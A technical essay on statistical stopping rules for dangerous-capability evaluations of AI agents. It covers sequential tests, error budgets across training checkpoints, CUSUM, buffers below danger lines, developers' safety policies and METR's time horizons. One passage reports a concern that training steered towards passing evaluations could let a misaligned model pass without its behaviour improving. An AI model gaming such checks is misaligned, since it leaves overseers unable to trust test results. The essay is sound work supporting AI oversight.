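Evaluations can end earlier or later than planned because money runs out, a release date moves, or a manager asks for another hundred runs. Some tests keep their error limits even then, and the easiest way to see why is to think of the test as a bet.

A hypothetical betting account starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 1.5 and each failure by 0.875, the two probability ratios from Wald's test before taking logarithms. If the true success rate is 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is below 20%, the average multiplier is less than 1 and the account tends to shrink. A quantity like this, which never goes negative and never grows on average, is called a nonnegative supermartingale.

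Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, limits how often such an account can ever get rich:

P(the account ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

If gamblers start with 1 and quit on reaching 20, at most one in twenty can reach 20, because otherwise their average holding would exceed 1, which is impossible. So an evaluator who halts only when the account reaches 20 will wrongly halt an acceptable model at most 5% of the time, however often anyone looks at the results and however long the runs continue. A second account with the bets reversed, on 20% against 30%, gives the same protection against clearing a dangerous model whose rate is 30% or higher.

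For this pair of rates, the extra guarantee moves the boundary from ln 19 to ln 20, which adds only about two runs to the average. If the evaluator runs out of money while both accounts are below 20, there is no verdict, so the developer has to decide beforehand what to do in that case. Halting is the choice that keeps missed crossings within their limit.

The price is much higher for an evaluator who does not want to name an acceptable rate. Wang and colleagues build a confidence interval that has to be right after every run simultaneously. In their simplest procedure, the interval after n runs extends on either side of the estimate by

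√[(2 ln(log n + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n],

where δ is the allowed chance that any interval in the whole series misses the true value. To decide whether a rate is above a threshold, the evaluator continues until the interval lies entirely on one side of it. If ε is the distance between the true rate and the threshold, the number of runs is of the order

[ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/ε)] / ε²,

and they prove that no method with this guarantee can improve on that order in general.

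The 1/ε² factor is the usual increase in runs as the gap narrows. The double logarithm is the further increase from not knowing the gap in advance, and it grows extremely slowly, from 1.1 at a distance of five percentage points to 2.2 at a hundredth of a point. The constants matter far more. With a threshold of 25% and a true rate of 20% or 30%, the simple procedure needs more than 3,000 runs to keep each error within 5%, compared with 200 for the fixed test. It assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for more variable results than the agent can produce. It also takes no advantage of the evaluator's indifference to rates between 20% and 30%. If the true rate equals the threshold, the procedure will probably never finish.

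The full Cer-Eval algorithm does better by measuring the variance as it runs. It groups benchmark questions on which the model seems to perform similarly, then draws the next question from the group that contributes most to the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on three benchmarks. On MMLU (general knowledge) and MATH, it needed 30–40% fewer questions than the full benchmark when they allowed an error margin 1.5 times as large, and 5–10% fewer at the same margin. On AlpacaEval, which compares written answers, it needed only 10% fewer at the looser margin.

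None of the intervals in these experiments missed its target. This suggests that the method is cautious, but the simulations had only 20 repetitions per scenario. A method that failed 5% of the time would have no failures in 20 repetitions about a third of the time. In the benchmark experiments, the target was the model's average on the full dataset, which is easier to estimate than its rate on all the tasks the dataset is supposed to represent.

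### A precision target instead of a verdict

AISI has released a tool called optstop that ends an evaluation early when the estimate is precise enough, rather than when it is clear which side of a threshold the model is on (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*).

Benchmarks usually contain many tasks of unequal difficulty, each attempted several times. For pass/fail scores, optstop gives every task i its own success rate θᵢ and ties these rates together:

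ln(θᵢ/(1 − θᵢ)) = μ + σzᵢ,

where μ is the level of a typical task, σ is the spread between tasks, and the zᵢ follow a standard bell curve. This is a hierarchical Bayesian model. It starts with a broad guess about μ and σ, revises the guess as results come in, and pulls the estimates for tasks with few attempts towards the group average.

From the revised guess, optstop calculates a credible interval, which contains the average success rate with a stated probability (97% by default) if the model's assumptions are right. Sampling stops when the interval is narrower than a target, or when further runs are barely narrowing it. AISI's *Optimal stopping* says that an evaluation that meets neither condition uses its full budget. The same two rules apply to single tasks, so the tool can drop a task that always gives the same result and use those attempts on other tasks.

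Pilditch tested optstop on pass/fail, graded and continuous scores, each at low, middling and high levels of performance. Each of the nine settings had about 200 tasks with ten attempts per task. The program completed all of the roughly 2,000 trials in each setting and recorded where it would have stopped, so the full and shortened estimates came from the same set of answers. With a target width of five percentage points, it would have skipped 57–97% of the trials. It would have skipped 59–84% in the pass/fail settings and the most with continuous scores, because each continuous score gives more information. The shortened estimates differed from the full ones by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

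Much of this saving was possible because the original plan included more trials than it needed. Pilditch also drew samples of the same reduced size without an adaptive rule, and for pass/fail scores their averages came within 1.7 points of the full result. So optstop was useful here mainly for determining how many trials were enough, which an evaluator would not have known beforehand. AISI acknowledges that the saving will be smaller for designs that plan fewer trials.

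When successes are rare, optstop can stop too early because a long run of failures narrows the interval quickly. To guard against this, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target whenever the estimated success rate is below 1%. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, since the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data with a nominal success rate of 1% (0.65% in the sample drawn). Optstop stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7% without the safeguard, compared with 910 trials and an estimate of 0.8% with it.

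This simulation switched the safeguard on for estimates below 10%, but the default threshold is 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% is above that default, so the safeguard might well have stayed off at trial 120, when it was needed.

A precision target does not by itself control the error rate of a threshold decision. In the agent example, with independent runs, a 97% interval five points wide takes about 1,200 runs at a true rate of 20%, while Wald's test needs about 103 to distinguish that model from one at 30%. At a true rate of 29%, the interval would typically extend from 26.5% to 31.5%, and sampling would stop with the danger line still inside it. Because the precision rule does not depend on where the line is, it uses more runs than necessary in easy cases and stops before hard ones are decided.

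An evaluator could choose a target width smaller than the gap between 20% and 30%, so that the interval cannot contain both. This requires reliable intervals, but in Pilditch's simulations the nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. If the intervals that miss the true rate are too low as often as they are too high, a developer who clears a model whenever the whole interval is below the danger line would wrongly clear a model at the line about 10% of the time, instead of the nominal 3%.

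Most of that shortfall arises because the interval describes the average over the tasks in the benchmark, while the simulation checked it against the average over all the tasks that the benchmark might have included. With ten attempts per task and the spread that Pilditch simulated, the choice of tasks contributes exactly as much variance as the randomness of the attempts. Ignoring half of the variance reduces the coverage of a 94% interval to about 82%.

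Pilditch describes optstop as guaranteeing the width of an interval, not its coverage, and contrasts precision rules with rules that decide between hypotheses. A precision target is sensible for a capability report, but a developer who has promised to halt at 30% needs a rule that decides between hypotheses.

### Putting a price on each run

All of these tests take the error limits as given. In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949) instead assigned a loss to each wrong action and each observation, and used these losses to decide at every stage whether to act or collect more data. They solved the problem explicitly for two actions and a constant loss per observation.

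In the agent example, suppose that 20% and 30% are equally likely beforehand, each run costs c, and a missed crossing costs M. Moving the lower boundary further out makes missed crossings rarer but lengthens the evaluation of acceptable models. When errors are rare, the two effects balance at

β ≈ c / (M × 0.0257),

where 0.0257 is the average evidence per run at a true rate of 20%. A 5% limit is therefore right only if a missed crossing is about as costly as 780 runs. If it is as costly as a million runs, the limit should be about 0.004%. Even so, clearing an acceptable model would take fewer than 400 runs on average, because the boundary grows only with the logarithm of the stakes. For serious harms, the price of runs is a poor excuse for a 5% limit, at least while the gap is ten points wide.

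*How to sample and when to stop sampling* (Adusumilli, 2025) drops the assumption that the two possible rates are known. A decision-maker compares two treatments with unknown average outcomes, and chooses when to stop testing and which treatment to adopt. The regret is the average outcome lost by adopting the wrong treatment plus the cost of the observations. Adusumilli looks for the rule that minimizes the largest possible regret.

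The best rule stops when the difference between the two treatments' averages, multiplied by the number of observations, passes a threshold. If both treatments have the same standard deviation σ and each observation costs c, the threshold must be proportional to σ^(4/3)/c^(1/3) for the units to be consistent. If observations become eight times as expensive, the threshold halves. Under the least favourable assumptions about the treatments, stopping adaptively takes 40% fewer observations on average than the best design with a fixed number of observations, for the same regret from wrong choices.

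Under those assumptions, the rule picks the worse treatment about 23% of the time. This is reasonable for a company comparing two website layouts, since the loss from a wrong choice is proportional to the difference between the layouts and the most troublesome differences are small. A halting decision compares one model with a fixed line, and the harm from a missed crossing may be enormous even when the model is only just past the line. A developer who used Adusumilli's threshold unchanged would treat a missed crossing and a false stop as equally bad.

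## Repeated checks during training and the buffer below the danger line

The tests so far assume that the model stays the same while the evaluator collects evidence. During training the model changes and usually becomes more capable, so a developer who wants to halt in time has to evaluate a series of checkpoints (saved states of the model). Each check adds another chance of a false stop, and a model that is acceptable at one check may cross the danger line before the next.

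### Dividing an error budget over the checks

Suppose the developer evaluates the agent at twenty checkpoints with 200 new runs each time, and the true success rate stays at the acceptable 20% throughout. Each check has a 5% chance of a false stop, so the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

This risk grows faster than the risk from looking repeatedly at one growing set of results, because each checkpoint needs new runs.

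The 64% is a worst case because it assumes the model stays at the highest acceptable rate. If the rate rises evenly from 1% at the first check to 20% at the last, the chance of a false stop is about 8%, and nearly all of it comes from the last three checks.

A developer can set an error budget, which limits the chance of any false stop during the whole training run. Dividing a 5% budget equally over twenty checks allows each check a 0.25% chance of a false stop, and keeps the total chance within 5% even if the results of different checks are correlated. To keep the chance of a missed crossing at 5% as well, the developer needs about 350 runs per check instead of 200, or 7,000 in total instead of 4,000.

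The shares can differ between checks. A developer who expects no danger early on could allow 0.1% for each of the first ten checks and 0.4% for each of the last ten. If nobody knows how many checks there will be, the developer can allow 5%/(k(k + 1)) at the kth check, which gives 2.5%, then 0.83%, then 0.42%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however long training lasts, but the twentieth check needs about 500 runs.

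Missed crossings don't need the same treatment if the measure stays past the line once it has crossed. A dangerous model with a 5% chance of passing one check has a 0.25% chance of passing two. Later checks can catch a crossing that an earlier one missed, but by then the developer will have trained a dangerous model.

Repeated checks make a mistaken pass more likely if the developer keeps testing until a checkpoint passes. A model that stays at the danger line and has a 5% chance of passing each check has a 64% chance of passing at least one of twenty independent checks. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a related concern about Anthropic's Claude 4 models in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. According to the system card (the report that accompanies a release), Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots during training and used the results to steer training towards passing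 them. nostalgebraist inferred that Anthropic had an unstated rule of continuing until enough evaluations passed, and doubted that this would prevent the release of a misaligned model. Steering adds to the problem of chance passes because training can improve the test results without improving the behaviour they are supposed to measure.

### Deriving the buffer

A check can only prevent a crossing that has not happened yet. Let L be the danger line and g the most that the measure can grow before the next check. If the model is past L at the next check, its true rate must already be above L − g now. So the developer has to halt reliably whenever the true rate is L − g or higher, which puts the trigger below that level by an allowance for sampling error:

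trigger = L − g − 1.645 · √((L − g)(1 − L + g)/n).

The factor 1.645 limits missed crossings to 5%. In the agent example, with a danger line of 30% and growth of two points per check, the developer has to halt a model whose true success rate is 28%. With 200 runs, the sampling allowance is 5.2 points and the trigger is 22.8%, so the developer halts at 46 or more successes.

A model with an acceptable rate of 20% reaches that trigger on about 16.5% of checks. If its rate stays at 20%, a false stop within four checks is slightly more likely than not. With 750 runs, the allowance shrinks to 2.7 percentage points, the trigger rises to 25.3%, and the chance of a false stop at 20% falls to about 0.02% per check.

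Those are more runs than error rates of 5% require. Growth has reduced the gap from ten points to eight, so about 305 runs would limit both error rates to 5% at a single check. To also keep the chance of a false stop across all twenty checks to 5%, the developer would need about 540 runs per check.

If checks are more frequent, the agent's success rate rises less between them, so each check needs fewer runs, but there are more checks. The table shows the runs needed while the success rate rises by 20 percentage points, with a 5% limit on each type of error at each check.

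| Growth between checks | Trigger | Runs per check | Runs over a 20-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24.2% | 245 | 4,900 |
| 2 points | 23.8% | 305 | 3,050 |
| 4 points | 22.9% | 530 | 2,650 |
| 5 points | 22.4% | 750 | 3,000 |

The total number of runs is lowest when growth between checks uses up roughly a third of the gap. If growth uses up the whole gap, no number of runs is enough, because an acceptable model could cross the danger line before the next check.

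Growth is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. With 200 runs at each of two checkpoints, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about four points, twice the growth the developer is trying to measure. The developer therefore has to fit a trend over many checkpoints or draw on experience with earlier models. Under METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a developer would work out scaling laws to forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed the thresholds. Such a forecast could supply g, if the developer can also estimate its error.

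Underestimating g can lead a developer to miss the last chance to stop before the agent crosses the danger line, and extra runs make this more likely. Suppose the agent grows by four points between checks instead of two, so that it is at 26% at the last check before it crosses. That check misses it about 15% of the time with 200 runs and a trigger of 46 successes, but about 32% of the time with 750 runs and the higher trigger. More runs justify a smaller allowance for sampling error, but that allowance also happened to give some protection against unexpected growth. A developer who is unsure about growth should increase g rather than rely on the sampling allowance.

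### Adding up evidence across checkpoints

Testing each checkpoint separately ignores the results from earlier ones. Change detection uses the whole sequence of results to identify when a process has shifted. Its standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

CUSUM uses the same increments as Wald's test: +0.405 for a success and −0.134 for a failure. The difference is that the total can never fall below zero. If ℓₖ is the increment from run k, the update rule is

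cₖ = max(0, cₖ₋₁ + ℓₖ), starting from c₀ = 0,

and the evaluator raises an alarm when c reaches a threshold h.

Without the floor at zero, good results early in training would hide later danger. After 1,000 runs at a true rate of 20%, an unrestricted total would be around −26. If the rate then jumped to 30%, it would take about 900 more runs just to bring the total back to zero.

CUSUM has no lower boundary at which the evaluator clears the model, so monitoring continues until there is an alarm, and if it continued forever it would eventually produce a false one. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that the probability of a false alarm is not well defined when the time of the change is unknown but not random. Statisticians therefore use the average run length, which is the average number of observations until a false alarm if no change ever occurs. In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed requiring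 an average run length of at least γ and then minimizing the worst-case average delay in detecting a change. He showed that CUSUM approximately achieves this when γ is large, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes that later work proved CUSUM exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for every γ.

The average run length is at least e^h, a bound given in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), so a threshold of ln γ is always high enough. After the change, each run raises the total by D on average, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the dangerous rate from the acceptable one. The average delay is therefore roughly

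ln γ / D.

At a true rate of 30%, D is 0.0282. For an average of one false alarm per 100,000 runs, ln γ is 11.5 and the delay is about 400 runs. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 80 runs to the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ.

The formula is accurate only for very large γ, and in this example it gives a higher threshold than necessary. With a threshold of 11.5, false alarms would be several million runs apart. According to a more exact approximation, a threshold a little under 8 is enough to limit false alarms to one per 100,000 runs, and it reduces the delay to about 240 runs.

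To compare this with an error budget, the developer has to convert the average run length into a probability over the whole training run. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* provides the justification: for large γ, the time to a false alarm follows approximately an exponential distribution. Twenty checks of 200 runs make 4,000 runs, so the chance of a false alarm during training is about

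1 − e^(−4,000/100,000) ≈ 4%.

CUSUM keeps false stops within the 5% limit with 200 runs per check, while separate tests needed 350. But its alarm may come one or two checks after the change.

The delay would be much shorter if each observation carried more evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to detecting when a language model begins to make things up. Each token in that setting provides about 3.5 units of evidence, over a hundred times as much as one run of the agent, so the theoretical delay is only a token or two. The paper's false-alarm rate is per token, and the rate per document is higher by a factor of the document's length. A developer likewise has to distinguish false alarms per agent run from false alarms per training run.

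CUSUM is designed for a sudden jump from 20% to 30%, but abilities may grow gradually. The total tends to rise once the true rate passes 24.8%. If the agent gains two points every 200 runs, the total rises on average by 1.3 during the check at 26%, 3.5 at 28% and 5.6 at 30%. These rises add up to 10.4, so with a threshold of 11.5 the alarm will usually come only after the agent has reached the danger line. CUSUM therefore does not replace the buffer. A developer who wants to halt before the agent reaches 30% has to calculate the increments for a lower rate, or lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

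### Crossings that the tests cannot see

The buffer formula assumes that the tests can detect the ability whose frequency they measure. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of tests that sometimes miss dangerous abilities. The model places danger on a single scale, y, and gives a set of tests a sensitivity r(y), the rate at which they detect that an AI system has reached level y.

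The evaluator's estimate is the highest level at which any test detects danger. Bova and colleagues assume that there are no false positives, so the estimate is a lower bound. If the true level is Y, the probability that the estimate is no higher than y is

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to Y.

The estimate stays at or below y only if every test between y and the true level fails to detect anything. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate eventually falls short of the true level by 1/k on average. For a danger line at y*, the probability of detecting that the system has crossed it is 1 − F(y*), which is zero at the crossing and grows as the system moves further past it.

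Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a danger line at 5, and a system that advances by one level per time step. With a sensitivity of 2, the average delay in detecting the crossing is half a step. With a sensitivity of 0.5, it is about one and a half steps, and the chance of never detecting the crossing is just under 10%.

In the next scenario, sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if nobody has had the resources to build harder tests. The better test suite still detects the crossing about 90% of the time, because it is likely to detect it between levels 5 and 6. The weaker suite now misses it 40% of the time, and its average delay falls to 1.27 steps only because the average excludes missed crossings. If the danger line is also moved above level 6, both suites miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

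Putting all the effort into tests above the danger line also works badly. The evaluator then learns little as the system approaches the line, and detection depends on the harder tests working once the system reaches them. In the example, moving the sensitive range above level 6 lengthens the average delay by about one step. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate and tests of more severe abilities. They also warn that competition between developers may cut investment in new tests. Estimates would then look accurate for a while and become badly wrong when systems outgrow the early tests.

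Under this model, the buffer needs a further allowance. The estimate cannot go below zero, but as long as the true level is above d, the chance that the estimate is more than d too low is e^(−kd). Keeping that chance to 5% requires an allowance of about 3/k, which is one and a half levels at a sensitivity of 2 and six levels at a sensitivity of 0.5. Six levels is more than the distance from zero to the danger line. At that lower sensitivity, a system at the line would get an estimate of zero about 8% of the time, so no trigger above zero would limit missed crossings to 5%. Repeating the same tests does not help in this model, because a test that has failed to detect an ability keeps failing.

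These numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues did not fit the model to real evaluations, and they say its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real tests can produce false positives, developers usually combine several test suites, and it is hard to infer sensitivity from published results. The model is more useful for showing which gaps in a test suite matter than for setting a trigger.

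### The intervals and buffers in developers' policies

The first version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a sixfold scaling buffer, a margin for how much further a model could be scaled up before reaching a dangerous level. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer. It could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

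A sixfold buffer in compute can mean a large gap in test scores. If the agent's success rate rose by two percentage points with every doubling of compute, a sixfold increase would add 5.2 points. With 200 runs, the trigger would have to be at 19.8%, and the developer would halt an acceptable model with a 20% success rate about half the time.

The same review extended Anthropic's evaluation interval from three months to six, so that evaluators would not have to rush the work of drawing out a model's full abilities. According to METR, version 2.2 of the policy required a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. The policy as rewritten in February 2026 instead commits Anthropic to publishing a report on its models' risks every three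 to six months.

Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 address the timing of evaluations. Naver, a South Korean technology company, aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Microsoft runs a preliminary assessment during and after pre-training, before deployment, and at least every six months. Amazon evaluates models during training and before deployment, but the passage METR quotes includes no fixed interval. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should run lighter evaluations at "appropriate trigger points", which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development.

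In the passages METR collected, no developer derives the interval between checks from a measured rate of growth and an allowance for sampling error. Whether six months is short enough depends on how fast scores rise. An agent that gained two points a month would gain twelve between checks, more than the ten-point gap between 20% and 30%.

OpenAI ties its checks to stages rather than dates. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says that it evaluates models and safeguards during research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. The review controls when a model gains wider access, but a model can change a great deal within the research stage. OpenAI does not specify a number of runs or a buffer in its description of these stages.

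Google DeepMind's current framework comes closest to the buffer formula. The company designs its alert thresholds to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, which is the purpose of the growth term g. If progress speeds up so much that the "safety buffer" is no longer adequate, the company may evaluate more often or adjust the thresholds. Its description of this process gives no growth rate, fixed interval or sampling allowance.

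After an alert, Google DeepMind may also update the threshold if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious. But raising the threshold after a model has reached it gives a dangerous model another opportunity to pass, and a developer who does this should include the probability of that happening in the error budget for missed crossings.

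## Locating the crossing point and the margin condition

The buffer formula needs a growth rate, which a developer can estimate by working out when earlier models passed a given level. Some thresholds are also positions on a scale, such as the length or difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* plots a model's success rate at each difficulty level and finds the difficulty at which the curve drops below a preset rate, such as 10%. The number of runs needed depends mostly on how steep the curve is near that point.

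### How the curve meets the line

Let x be a position on the scale, with the whole range having length 1. Let η(x) be the success rate at x, L the level of interest, and t the point where the curve crosses L. The margin condition with exponent k requires that, near t,

|η(x) − L| ≥ c · |x − t|^(k − 1)

for some positive constant c and some k of at least 1. Ramdas, Póczos and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Active Learning With Uniform Feature Noise*, add an upper bound of the same form, so that k describes the curve's actual shape. They set L at 50%, but their results carry over to other levels. With a line at 30%, an evaluator could count each failure as a success with probability 2/7, which turns a 30% rate into exactly 50%.

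With k = 1, the curve jumps. The agent's success rate might be 20% up to some checkpoint and 40% afterwards, so it is always at least ten points from the 30% line. With k = 2, the curve crosses in a roughly straight line. If the rate rises steadily from 10% to 50% over training, c is 0.4, and the rate is four points from the line at a tenth of the range from the crossing. With k = 3 and the same c, the rate at that distance may be only 0.4 points from the line, because the difference shrinks with the square of the distance. A smooth curve that levels off exactly at the line and then continues to rise usually has k = 4, which makes the crossing even harder to locate.

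### Runs placed in advance and runs placed adaptively

The evaluator can spread n runs over the scale in advance, or choose each position after seeing the earlier results. Ramdas and colleagues give the minimax rate for both, meaning the smallest worst-case average error in t that any method can guarantee. Without constants and logarithmic factors, these are

placed in advance: n^(−1/(2k − 1))

placed adaptively: n^(−1/(2k − 2)).

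At k = 1 the adaptive exponent is infinite, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. Ramdas and colleagues credit both rates to a 2007 paper by Castro and Nowak.

The exponents follow from the same reasoning that gave 1/gap² for a yes-or-no decision. Suppose two curves cross the line at points separated by a distance a. They can be identical except in a window of width about a, where they differ by about a^(k − 1). Only runs inside the window help distinguish the curves, and each provides information proportional to the square of that difference, a^(2k − 2). If the evaluator spreads n runs evenly, about n·a of them fall in the window, and the total information is proportional to n·a^(2k − 1). An adaptive evaluator can put nearly all n runs there, which raises the total to n·a^(2k − 2). Setting each total equal to a constant and solving for a gives the two rates.

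| Crossing | Within a tenth of the range: in advance | Within a tenth: adaptive | Within a hundredth: in advance | Within a hundredth: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump (k = 1) | 10 | about 3 | 100 | about 7 |
| Straight (k = 2) | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Flat (k = 3) | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 billion | 100 million |

These numbers leave out constants, so they are useful only for comparison. The adaptive figure happens to be about right for the straight crossing in the agent example, where a standard error of a tenth of the range takes about 130 runs if every run is near the crossing and the slope is known. For the jump from 20% to 40%, the table's figures are far too low, because a single success or failure is weak evidence about which side of the jump a checkpoint is on.

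### Noisy bisection

Ordinary bisection tests the midpoint, discards the half that cannot contain the crossing, and repeats. If the results are noisy, one misleading run can make the search discard the wrong half permanently. *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Ramdas and Singh, 2018) describes a probabilistic version, which Burnashev and Zigangirov published in 1974. It gives every possible location a weight and never discards any.

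Suppose the developer has saved 100 checkpoints, and the agent's success rate jumps from 20% to 40% at one of them.

1. Give each checkpoint a 1% weight as the possible location of the jump.
2. Run the agent once at the checkpoint that splits the total weight in half, which at the start is number 50.
3. If the run succeeds, double the weight of every location up to 50, because a success is twice as probable after the jump as before it. If the run fails, multiply those weights by 0.75 (the ratio of 60% to 80%). Then rescale all the weights to add up to 100%.
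4. Find the new halfway point, which is checkpoint 38 after a success and 56 after a failure, and run the agent there.
5. Continue until one checkpoint has 95% of the weight.

A run at the halfway point provides about 0.035 bits of information, and picking one checkpoint out of 100 takes 6.6 bits. The search therefore takes around 190 runs, plus perhaps 60 to confirm the answer. If the developer had saved 200 checkpoints, the search would take only about 29 more runs. The developer would need about 8,000 runs for the same confidence if they were spread evenly over the 100 checkpoints.

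Most of this advantage disappears if the rate rises in a straight line. The agent succeeds 26% of the time ten checkpoints before the crossing and 34% of the time ten checkpoints after it, and the developer needs about 350 runs to tell these rates apart with 5% error limits. One checkpoint before and after the crossing, the rates are 29.6% and 30.4%, and telling them apart takes about 35,000 runs. The developer can realistically find the crossing to within ten checkpoints, but not the exact checkpoint.

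Bisection also assumes that the curve crosses the line only once. If the agent's ability rises, dips and rises again, the search may find a later crossing and miss the first.

A developer can search saved checkpoints like this after training, to find when a crossing happened or which acceptable version of the model came last. During training, later checkpoints do not exist yet, so the developer can only extrapolate. Even if the rate follows a straight line, estimating it at the latest checkpoint takes four times as many runs as estimating it with the same precision at the middle of the period observed so far. Forecasting it beyond the latest checkpoint by half the length of that period takes 13 times as many.

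### When nobody knows k

The Burnashev–Zigangirov method needs c and k in advance, because they determine how far apart the test points should be and how much each result should shift the weights. But k describes the curve very close to the crossing, where runs are least informative. A curve that is almost flat for a twentieth of the range on either side of the crossing, and then rejoins the agent's straight curve, never differs from it by more than two percentage points. Telling the two apart takes at least 5,800 runs, even if the developer places every run where the difference is largest. A developer who assumes k = 2 could therefore report a precise crossing point for a curve that is almost flat for a tenth of the range around the crossing.

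Ramdas and Singh achieved the adaptive rate, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing c or k. Their method divides a fixed budget equally between several rounds. In the first round, the evaluator spreads the runs over the whole range and estimates the crossing. In each later round, the evaluator spreads them over an interval half as wide as the last one, centred on the latest estimate. A budget of 1,000 runs would allow at most about five rounds of 200.

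The interval may eventually become too narrow for the runs to resolve, and the crossing may end up outside it. This adds little error because the intervals keep halving, so the estimate cannot move much further. The proof assumes that k is at least 2, which excludes jumps.

The method works for a fixed budget but not for a target accuracy. A developer who uses 1,000 runs gets an estimate whose error shrinks at nearly the best possible rate, but can't tell from the method how large the error is. *Noise-adaptive Margin-based Active Learning and Lower Bounds under Tsybakov Noise Condition* (Wang and Singh, 2016) extended the approach to scales with many dimensions and listed as an open problem whether a method without tuning could work towards a target error instead. This is a serious limitation for stopping thresholds, because a developer needs to know the likely error to set the buffer.

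Related research measures excess error, which is how much more often a learned rule misclassifies a random point than the best rule would. Misplacing the crossing point by an amount a adds an excess error of about a^k. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning*, showed that adaptive methods can beat the usual rates for many kinds of rule, not only thresholds on a line, without knowing the noise parameters. For samples drawn at random, he gave an upper limit on the excess error of order n^(−k/(2k − 1)), apart from a logarithmic factor.

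Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, removed that factor in August 2026, after the question had been open for twenty years. (Tsybakov noise is another name for the margin condition.) Let d be the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of rules is, which is 1 for thresholds on a line. In terms of k, the best possible guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ is, up to a constant,

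[(d + ln(1/δ)) / n]^(k/(2k − 1)).

With d = 1 and 1,000 samples, the old factor could have multiplied the guaranteed error by up to about 4.6 at k = 2. The exponent is unchanged. The result applies to random samples, so it does not speed up a search that chooses its own test points. It also does not help a developer determine k.

### Fitting a logistic curve

Evaluators usually avoid these slow rates by assuming a shape for the whole curve. The standard choice is logistic:

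P(success at x) = 1 / (1 + e^(b(x − t))),

where t is the point at which the success rate is 50% and b is the steepness. There are only two unknowns, and runs far from the crossing help to estimate them. The error in t shrinks as n^(−1/2) even if the evaluator places every run in advance, compared with n^(−1/3) for a straight crossing without the assumption.

If the success rate falls from 90% to 10% over the middle half of the range, about 1,200 evenly spread runs give a standard error of one hundredth of the range. The table above lists a million runs for the same precision. Constants account for some of this difference, but the gap between the two methods also widens as the required precision increases.

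The number of runs needed also depends on the chosen level. On a logistic curve, with runs placed near the crossing, locating the 10% point that Irregular suggests takes about 2.8 times as many runs as locating the 50% point, and locating the 80% point takes about 1.6 times as many.

A logistic curve always has a nonzero slope at its crossing point, so an evaluator who fits one has assumed that k = 2. If the true curve has a different shape, the estimate converges to the wrong point, and more runs only make the evaluator more confident in it.

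### METR's time horizon

The best-known estimate of this kind is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes half the time. METR timed human experts on a set of tasks and had models attempt the same ones. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model made about eight attempts at each task, and METR fitted a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. The original estimate of the 50% horizon for OpenAI's o3 was about 110 minutes. METR also reports an 80% horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

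This worked well while the crossing was in the middle of the range. The original tasks took humans between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), so they included many that o3 could do and many that it could not. For newer models, the crossing has moved to the upper end of the range, where METR has few tasks. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, around an estimate of about 12 hours, and its interval for Claude Mythos Preview is 8.5 to 55 hours.

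The top of the Mythos interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the interval spans about eleven months of progress, and METR cannot tell where in that span the model falls. Narrowing the interval to one doubling would take around seven times as much evidence.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, lists the causes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*: there are far fewer very long tasks than short or medium ones, METR has more often had to guess how long the long ones take a human, and the best models now solve nearly the whole set. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee likewise explains that it is hard to put an upper limit on a model's horizon without enough tasks that the model fails.

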